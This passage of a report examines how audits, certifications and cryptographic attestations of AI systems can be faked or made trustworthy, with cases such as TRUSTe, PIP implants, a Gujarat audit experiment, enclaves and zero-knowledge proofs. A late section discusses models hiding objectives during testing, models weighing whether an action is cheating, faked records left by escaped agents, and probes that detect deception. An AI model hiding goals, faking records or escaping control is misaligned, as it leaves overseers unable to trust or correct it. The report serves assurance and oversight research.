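As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations. The clearest official response has come from the accounting profession, which did not name Delve. CPA firms already review one another's work, and in May the AICPA told reviewers to examine SOC 2 work more closely. A firm whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients has not met professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address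 SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as impossibly short timelines, may now compare about five reports signed by different partners. Since 1 June, AICPA staff have also planned to contact review teams early.

Comparing reports is the right method, because each one can look convincing by itself, as Peter Ashley-Russell's fake silver spoons did. Customers can rarely do this, since SOC 2 reports are confidential and each customer usually sees only one. A leak made it possible to compare hundreds of them. A buyer can still look up when an auditor last had a peer review and ask to see the result. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) describes the database to use.

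Regulators could also use US consumer law against the supplier. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has recently revived a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company can be liable for giving others the tools to deceive. A pre-written page of false security claims might count as such a tool, if a regulator could prove that the supplier had provided one. The customers who published it could also face liability. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it.

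### TRUSTe's missing reviews

The FTC had used the same doctrine in 2014 against TRUSTe, a privacy certifier. In Edelman's view, TRUSTe's lax standards attracted untrustworthy sites. His comparison with BBBOnline supports this view, because that competing seal programme had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to certify better sites.

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The companies kept their seals, and a visitor who clicked on a seal would have reached a genuine TRUSTe page.

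The doctrine applied to a smaller matter. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008 but recertified clients whose websites still called it a non-profit. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented on this count because the description had been true when TRUSTe supplied it. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped review, and a proper review could easily cost a certifier more than that.

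### The implants nobody tested

Certifiers can also make every scheduled visit and still fail to examine the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for about 300,000 women. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared to regulators.

European law required PIP to choose and pay an approved certifier, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. The inspectors checked PIP's quality system, but they never had an implant tested and didn't examine business records that might have shown what the company was buying. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

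A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. Courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability to the women. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might break the rules. German courts then rejected the claim that had prompted the ruling. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

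PIP deceived its certifier, so this was not simply a case of a certificate issued without checks. But the certification rules made the deception easy, because they let a certifier grant a certificate without opening the product. The EU has since required certifiers of such devices to make surprise inspections at least once every five years and to test samples. ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI has a similar gap, because a certifier can grant a certificate without running any of the company's models.

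### An experiment with 473 factories

TRUSTe and TÜV Rheinland both charged the companies they certified, but two scandals aren't enough to show that the fees caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

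Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The researchers took 473 factories and assigned about half at random to a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
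- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover careful measurement and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often picked a number that would pass, perhaps without measuring anything.

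The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors can't explain the result. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters cut it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to punish very high readings once it could see them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

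The experiment made all its changes at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have done little without the repeat checks, or the higher fee may have mattered most. The experiment also tested audits that factories bought just to have a document for the regulator, and an honest auditor could only cause them trouble.

### In defence of auditors whom clients pay

Most auditing works the way Gujarat's did, with the client choosing and paying the auditor. Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and manufacturers pay UL to test their products. These systems have lasted a long time, so payment by the client does not by itself make auditing fail. An auditor with hundreds of clients has a reputation worth far more than any one fee, and it can lose its licence or be sued. Clients may also choose better than random assignment would, because they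 know which auditors understand their business.

Regulators sometimes punish auditors who do not check. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* compares the Delve allegations with the case of BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged over fabricated audit documents in more than 1,500 filings. In 2024 the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies. An official inspection programme had already found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits it examined, yet the firm still had many clients.

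Some buyers also check. According to DeepDelver, many large customers never opened the Delve report, but others asked for the penetration test behind it, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals when it couldn't produce one. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says such conduct is probably not the norm and calls SOC 2 a valuable tool when auditors apply it properly. That seems fair, though nobody has checked a random sample of SOC 2 reports the way the researchers checked readings in Gujarat.

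The threat of losing its reputation gives an audit firm less reason to be honest when fees are low. Suppose an honest audit costs a firm $8,000 in staff time, and signing a template costs $1,000. At a fee of $13,000, a firm with 100 clients earns $500,000 a year honestly. Signing templates would earn it an extra $700,000 in the first year, but if someone caught it at the end of that year, it would lose the $500,000 it could have earned in every later year. The firm therefore makes more money by auditing honestly, as long as it plans to stay in business. At a fee of $8,000, honest audits earn no profit, so the firm has no future profits to lose by getting caught. Price competition, which the CPAs quoted by the Journal of Accountancy complain about, therefore weakens the main argument for trusting auditors paid by their clients.

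### Could Gujarat's rules work for AI evaluators?

Repeat checks would carry over best to AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had invented ten results, there would be only an 11% chance that the sample missed all of them. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same instructions, and it would have to allow for chance variation in the model's answers. This is practical for automated tests. But two specialists who each spend two weeks looking for ways to misuse a model might honestly find different ones, so a disagreement between them would prove little.

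A central pool of money is also feasible. Developers could pay a levy into it, and a body they don't control could pay evaluators a fixed fee. Buyers could fund the pool instead. If 50 hospitals split the cost of a $10,000 audit of a billing agent, each would pay $200, though each would prefer to let the others pay. But a pool wouldn't make an evaluator like METR more independent, because METR depends on developers for access, not for fees. Evaluators of frontier models would also need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

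Random assignment is the part least likely to work for AI. Auditors in Gujarat all took the same kinds of measurement, and there were enough of them. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and they specialise. A lottery might send a biosecurity team to test an agent's hacking skills. It might also pick an evaluator that has financial ties to a competitor or can't keep the model secure. With only two or three suitable candidates, the developer would soon know them all, and random assignment would do little to deter an evaluator from trying to please it.

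An outside body could still choose the evaluator from a list of qualified ones, and the developer could object only to a stated conflict of interest. This would stop the developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, which was the purpose of random assignment. Actual random assignment might work for ordinary AI agents, because many more firms have the skills to evaluate them.

The factories in Gujarat also faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it. Most AI evaluations have no agreed limit. Better incentives could lead an evaluator to report truthfully that a billing agent discloses records in 3% of tests, but the hospital would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

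## Can cryptography make an AI attestation hard to fake?

Better-paid auditors and repeat checks make an honest audit more likely, but they don't stop a vendor from attaching the result to another product or changing the product afterwards. Cryptography can prevent some of this by letting a buyer confirm who made a statement and whether anyone has altered it, without trusting the website that displays it.

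### Building a signed attestation

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, whether the file contains one word or an entire AI model. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to a file is easy to detect. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

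A *digital signature* uses two linked keys. The evaluator keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. The evaluator signs the hash of a statement with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If a vendor changes a single digit of the statement, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

Suppose an evaluator sends version A of the hospital's billing agent 200 requests for other patients' records, and the agent refuses 190 of them. The evaluator then signs a statement with six elements.

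| Element | In the example | False sign it blocks | How a faker could still get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of version A's files, including its instructions and list of tools | Transfer; later alteration | Run different files where the buyer can't see them |
| Test-set hash | Hash of the 200 requests | Overstatement of what the evaluator tested | Choose easy requests from the start |
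| Score | 190 of 200 refused | Overstatement of the result | Advertise a better score and hope nobody opens the statement |
| Date | 3 December 2026 | Later alteration, by showing which changes came after the test | Persuade the evaluator to backdate it |
| Issuer's key | The evaluator's public key | Impersonation; also invented signs, if buyers accept only keys on a trusted list | Steal the private key |
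| Expiry | 3 March 2027 | Later alteration, by limiting how long an old result counts | Change the agent before that date |

None of these elements blocks empty issue, because an evaluator can sign "190 of 200" without sending a single request.

The test-set hash lets the evaluator keep its questions secret, so the vendor can't train the agent on them. In a dispute, the evaluator can show the questions to a regulator, who hashes them and compares the result with the hash in the signed statement. An outsider could guess a short or predictable list of questions and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the evaluator should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

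The hospital manager's software could check the signature and the expiry date in a fraction of a second. She can check the model hash herself if she downloads the agent and hashes its files, but if the vendor runs the agent, it can send her the right hash and secretly run another model.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

A signature remains mathematically valid even if the evaluator later discovers a mistake or a thief steals the evaluator's private key. Buyers therefore also need a public register of which attestations the evaluator has issued and which it has revoked.

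An intruder who gets into a signing system can issue false certificates with genuine signatures. This happened in July 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached a genuine website. The intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar's signature was genuine.

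DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys allowed for Google's sites. Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including genuine ones used on Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt in September.

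Google engineers responded by designing public certificate logs that nobody can secretly edit. A log arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it, and the log's operator signs the hash at the top. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018. Website owners can use the logs to find certificates they never requested, though logging doesn't prevent false certificates from being issued.

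An AI evaluator could use a log in the same way to find attestations that someone had signed with its stolen key. The evaluator could also log each test before running it. This would make it hard for a developer to have 27 versions tested and publish only the best result, which LMArena's old rules allowed.

Revocation works only if the buyer's software checks for it. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when the revocation service didn't respond, and an attacker who controls the network can block the response. Short validity periods limit the damage. The maximum for new web certificates fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. An AI evaluator could likewise issue attestations that last a month and renew them with little effort if the model's hash hasn't changed.

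### Signed models and signed photographs

An impostor on a model-sharing site can copy a developer's model card but can't sign files with the developer's key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a replaced file. An impostor can still sign the files with its own key, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. The user also can't tell from the signature how the model behaves.

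Cameras can sign photographs in a similar way. Under a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, a camera hashes each photo and signs the hash together with details such as the time and the camera model. Editing software can then add signed records of later changes.

Nikon brought this feature to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a photographer got around it using the multiple-exposure mode, which lays one picture over another. He combined an unsigned picture from a different camera with a new exposure, and the Z6III signed the result as an authentic photo. Nikon suspended its authenticity service in September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

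The camera and its key were genuine, like UL's stolen holographic labels. A flaw in the camera's software let it sign an image of a scene it had never photographed, so anyone who relies on a signing device also relies on its software.

### Hardware that reports what code it ran

Some processors can report which code they are running. They contain a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which encrypts its memory and shuts out the computer's other software, even if the owner wants to look inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the enclave's code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

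According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), a buyer has to check three things in the attestation report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hash must match code she already trusts, and the report must include a fresh number she supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to run AI safety tests. Their design serves a developer that won't reveal its model, an auditor that won't reveal its test, a regulator that agrees the test with the auditor, and a user who wants to know that the model answering her is the one that passed. It has three steps:

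1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the developer sends it in encrypted form to an enclave, which compresses it and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor check the code of a new enclave, then send it the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed record of what it tested.
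3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the published record. Each answer reaches the user with a signed record that links it to her question, the model and the audit score.

The third step would solve the hospital manager's problem, because she would no longer have to take the vendor's word for which model was answering.

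Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave, and also on a graphics processor (GPU) with the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
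|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the reference summary (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. The gap between the first and last columns comes mainly from compression and a lower limit on text length.

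The cost is a bigger problem. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their own prices give that figure for the ordinary processor and about 48 times for the enclave. They expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Users of such a system still have to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, which also ran the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, so a chip's report is good evidence but not proof. An auditor could repeat the test on chips from several makers, and users could then rely on whichever maker they trusted. But each additional chip would hold a copy of the secret model, and a flaw in any of them could leak it.

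The preparation step shows that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. If the auditor tests the compressed copy and customers get the original, the score is for a model the customers aren't using.

Even so, an enclave, unlike a signature, can stop an evaluator from inventing a score for a test it never ran, as long as the evaluator has to publish the enclave's report. This blocks one form of empty issue, but only for tests that a program can run unaided, so an enclave can't confirm, for example, that a specialist spent two weeks looking for ways to misuse a model.

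### Proving a result without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. The developer then proves that a model with those weights gives certain answers to certain questions. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything more about the weights. If the questions are a safety test, the answers determine the model's score.

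These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying tables *A* and *B* gives *C*. Once the developer has committed to *C*, the checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For tables with 4,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion. If the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number near two billion, as a clock wraps round at twelve, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Real proof systems use more complex random checks and hide the numbers with random masks.

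The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle models with 400 billion.

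Anthropic's researchers and their university partners tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU and that a computer can check a proof in about 17 seconds. The researchers also proved mathematically that the protocol is sound, but Anthropic warns that the code may not match the protocol exactly.

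Among other recent systems, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers a complete reply, including the model's random word choices, while *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proves only a few parts of the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for models of many sizes, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove what a commercial service actually runs.

| System | Largest model in a main test | What the proof covers | Reported time | Hides the weights? |
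|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds of one GPU's time | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation | 1,259 seconds, without a GPU | No |
| Solberg | 32 billion | A complete reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | A 512-token challenge | 130.6 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the model | Yes |
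| Song | 0.6 billion | Random samples from a complete reply | 450 seconds | Designed to, but part of the proof of secrecy is unfinished |

Proving an exam result is now practical. A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so FlashProve could prove 200 answers in about half an hour on one GPU, after a one-time 39 minutes to commit to the model. Free-text answers, such as the billing agent's refusals, are harder to prove. Solberg points out that FlashProve has only a looser check for whole replies, doesn't check the random choice of words, and accepts replies that have been cut short. His own system checks all of this for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, or about $13 for 200 requests. But each of his proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

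Proving every customer's reply is still impractical, because FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use. A provider could instead commit to every reply and then prove a random 1% of them. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 500 replies, the chance that none of them would be checked is less than 1%, but for 50 replies it is about 60%.

Checking only part of a calculation carries a similar risk. In Lim and Yong's largest test, two of the five proved parts contain the prompt and the answer, so only three are picked at random, out of 161. A provider that swapped the whole model would certainly fail, but one that tampered with a single part would escape detection about 98% of the time. At the default settings of Song's system, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply and still pass.

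Song also raises a more basic objection, that the other systems prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model, while customers usually use the original. The systems need the copy because exact proofs require whole numbers, whereas AI services calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware. Solberg's copy and the original agreed on the most likely next word only 86% of the time on one set of texts, though for two other models the copies' exam scores were within two percentage points of the originals'. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the copy. Otherwise, the proof has the same weakness as an audit of a compressed model.

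### Integrity and truthfulness

All these methods protect what Wasi and colleagues call *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the reported values since they were signed. They contrast integrity with *truthfulness*, meaning that the values came from a representative test that nobody had manipulated. Results from an unrepresentative or manipulated test can therefore still have a valid signature.

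The billing agent's test could have this flaw. Suppose all 200 requests ask directly for another patient's records, and the agent refuses 95% of them. People who want those records might pretend to be a worried daughter or a doctor on a night shift, and the agent might refuse only 60% of those requests. The signed statement would still be accurate, and an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the 95% figure.

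Wasi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors rerun the developer's tests on data with the same hash. This would expose an invented score, but an auditor who repeats an easy test will get the same flattering result. Two of their other suggestions would help more: requiring developers to explain why they chose a particular measure, and having outsiders make surprise checks on the live system. An auditor who wrote new questions for those checks could find flaws that the easy test missed, such as the agent's trust in worried daughters.

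### Can any test of behaviour support the biggest claims?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even a well-designed behavioural test isn't enough to support some safety claims. Governments increasingly want evidence that an advanced model has no hidden objectives and won't deceive the people in charge of it. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so the test can't distinguish them.

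The strength of this argument depends on how well a model can hide an objective. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model conceals it perfectly, the chance is still 5% after 10,000 clean tests. But if each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, 300 clean tests reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that today's models don't hide everything, and that many important claims don't depend on the models' motives. AISI caught models considering in writing whether an action would be cheating, and METR found faked records in the transcripts of OpenAI's escaped agents. An evaluator can also argue that a model isn't capable of a particular harm, or that the company's controls would stop it. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence about bias, robustness and whether a model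 has a given ability, which covers most of what a hospital needs to know about a billing agent.

The reply is weaker for frontier models. Evaluators only know about the concealment they have detected, and a model that recognises tests by some common feature could behave well in all 300. As models become more capable, evaluators will also find it harder to argue that a model couldn't do serious harm if it tried.

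Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the model's internal workings as well, though they admit the methods aren't yet mature enough to be conclusive. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

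Outside evaluators also rarely get the access to model weights that a probe requires. An enclave could help by running the auditor's probe on the model without revealing the model to the auditor. The auditor would still need examples of deceptive answers to train the probe, and the probe could miss deception that looks different inside the model from those examples.

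## What do current laws and assurance schemes do about false AI attestations?

Cryptography can show who signed a statement and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but the penalties for signing a false one come from several laws. The newest American laws cover only the largest AI developers and the worst risks, while a much older ban on deceptive advertising covers almost every company.

### Penalties for false statements

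| Rule | Who has to obey it | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for the large developers, about following their own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
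| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Materially false or misleading reports to the state | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FTC Act's ban on deception | Most businesses | Claims likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase | FTC | Usually nothing for a first violation; $53,088 for each breach of an FTC order |
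| FTC impersonation rule, since 2024 | Most businesses | Posing as another organisation or a government agency, or falsely claiming its endorsement | FTC | $53,088 per knowing violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Skipping the required assessment or misusing the CE mark; misleading the authorities | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities |

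SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example through help with a biological weapon. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that falsely wrote there that METR had tested whether its model could help with bioweapons would break the law, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

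SB 53 doesn't cover most of the false signs that a hospital is likely to see. The vendor of a billing agent probably hasn't trained a frontier model, and a lie about how often the agent reveals patients' records has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. California's AB 489 would help only if the agent posed as a licensed health professional. Companies that can face penalties under SB 53 would probably worry more about the publicity, since the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

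New York's law adds reports that the public won't see. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The ban on false statements applies to these confidential filings. State officials, but not customers, will be able to compare them with a developer's advertising.

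In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what really happened. Investors sued, pointing to this difference, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed, partly because of it.

The judge also ruled that investors could sue over Cruise's claim that its cars had "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines Level 4. They couldn't sue over Cruise's description of the cars as "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. By the same reasoning, a court could test a vendor's claim to be "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", but might not be able to test "independently audited", because the AI industry has no agreed definition of an audit. Pao and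 colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, non-technical language in public because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition, which is sound legal advice but gives buyers vaguer claims.

The FTC doesn't need a technical definition, because it treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company has no reasonable evidence for it. Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found about 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than a coin toss. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool was trained only for academic writing.

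Workado settled and paid nothing. The order requires the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, and tell customers about the settlement. A company can therefore often keep the money it made from a first false claim, and it risks a fine only if it then violates the order.

The impersonation rule is tougher because the FTC can seek a penalty for the first knowing violation. It protects the names of non-profits as well as businesses, so a vendor that put METR's logo on a test METR never ran could face a fine even if METR had no registered trademark. Another FTC rule from 2024 forbids a company from claiming that an organisation it controls provides independent reviews of a category of products that includes its own. This could apply to a vendor's invented "safety institute" if the institute claimed to rate rivals' products too. The FTC doesn't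 appear to have used either rule against a false AI safety badge.

The penalties may also be too small. Suppose the FTC counted one violation for each hospital that bought a defective agent because of a false badge. A vendor that gained $60,000 from each hospital, as in the earlier example, would keep almost $7,000 of it even after paying the maximum penalty of $53,088. To remove that profit, the FTC would also have to recover the hospitals' money, which the law allows it to seek when a company breaks one of these rules.

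### What a CE mark will mean on an AI system

A CE mark is a company's declaration that its product meets the EU laws that require the mark. The company puts the mark on the product, often without any outside check, but a buyer can easily mistake it for a sign of independent checking.

The AI Act requires the CE mark only on high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have separate duties, and their models don't get the mark. A billing agent that only explains charges probably wouldn't count as high-risk either. EU law forbids companies to put the mark on products that don't need it, so a CE mark on that agent would be a false sign.

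| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI for a listed use, such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI for a listed biometric use, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider itself if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise usually an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product that already needs a safety assessment, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

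The outside body is called a *notified body*, and a national authority must first judge it competent and independent. If it took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the CE mark. Readers can therefore tell whether an outside body was involved, but not how well it did its job. TÜV Rheinland, for example, was the notified body for PIP's breast implants.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. CEPA reports that the European standards bodies published the first standard, on providers' quality controls, in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, authorities will presume that companies following it comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with this standard but doesn't replace it. A vendor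 that treats its ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act overstates what the certifier checked.

### Who may certify

Fines deal with companies that lie about a check, but buyers also need to know whether the checker was competent. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, was published in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against that standard, followed in 2025, so companies could get certificates for about a year and a half before certifiers had common rules specific to AI. In January 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited BSI, the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

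ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for all certifiers of management systems. An accreditation body checks a certifier's records, watches its auditors at work and can suspend its accreditation. A certifier may not sell consulting on management systems, which prevents it from certifying its own advice. It must also stop clients from using its mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. If the billing agent's vendor displayed its ISO/IEC 42001 mark as proof that the agent was safe, the hospital manager could complain to the certifier, which would have to act and could eventually withdraw the certificate.

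These rules don't bind unaccredited certifiers, and they don't make a certificate cover more than its stated scope. CEPA notes that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. The United States promotes a different framework, written by its federal standards agency, NIST, but there is no comparable official certificate for it. A badge reading "NIST-certified AI" would therefore be fake, even though NIST is a real agency.

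According to Desai, the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, which covers individual AI agents. This brings in a licensed accountant but doesn't remove AIUC's own conflicts of interest. Desai calls the offering promising, though her firm, Schellman, is an accredited AIUC-1 auditor and stands to gain from it.

Auditors of frontier models have no equivalent accreditation system. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is trying to develop standards for them and doesn't sell audits itself. Brundage and his colleagues' proposal for four levels of assurance comes from this work. They also want quality standards strict enough to keep audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise, the number of auditors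 to grow rapidly, and developers to have stronger incentives to hire them. The first two aims conflict, because examining new firms slows their entry into the market.

American accounting has a stronger form of oversight. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Congress also barred those firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar board for AI could inspect auditors' working papers, which customers never see. But it would have to act on its findings, as the audit firm BF Borgers kept many clients despite poor inspection results.

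### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Its four points cover internal controls on models, the staff who run them, outside assessment of whether the controls work, and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

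The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

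*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the deadline for hiring one by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, then truthfully announce that it had an external auditor under the White House accord before anyone had checked anything. Many customers would take this to mean that the company had been audited.

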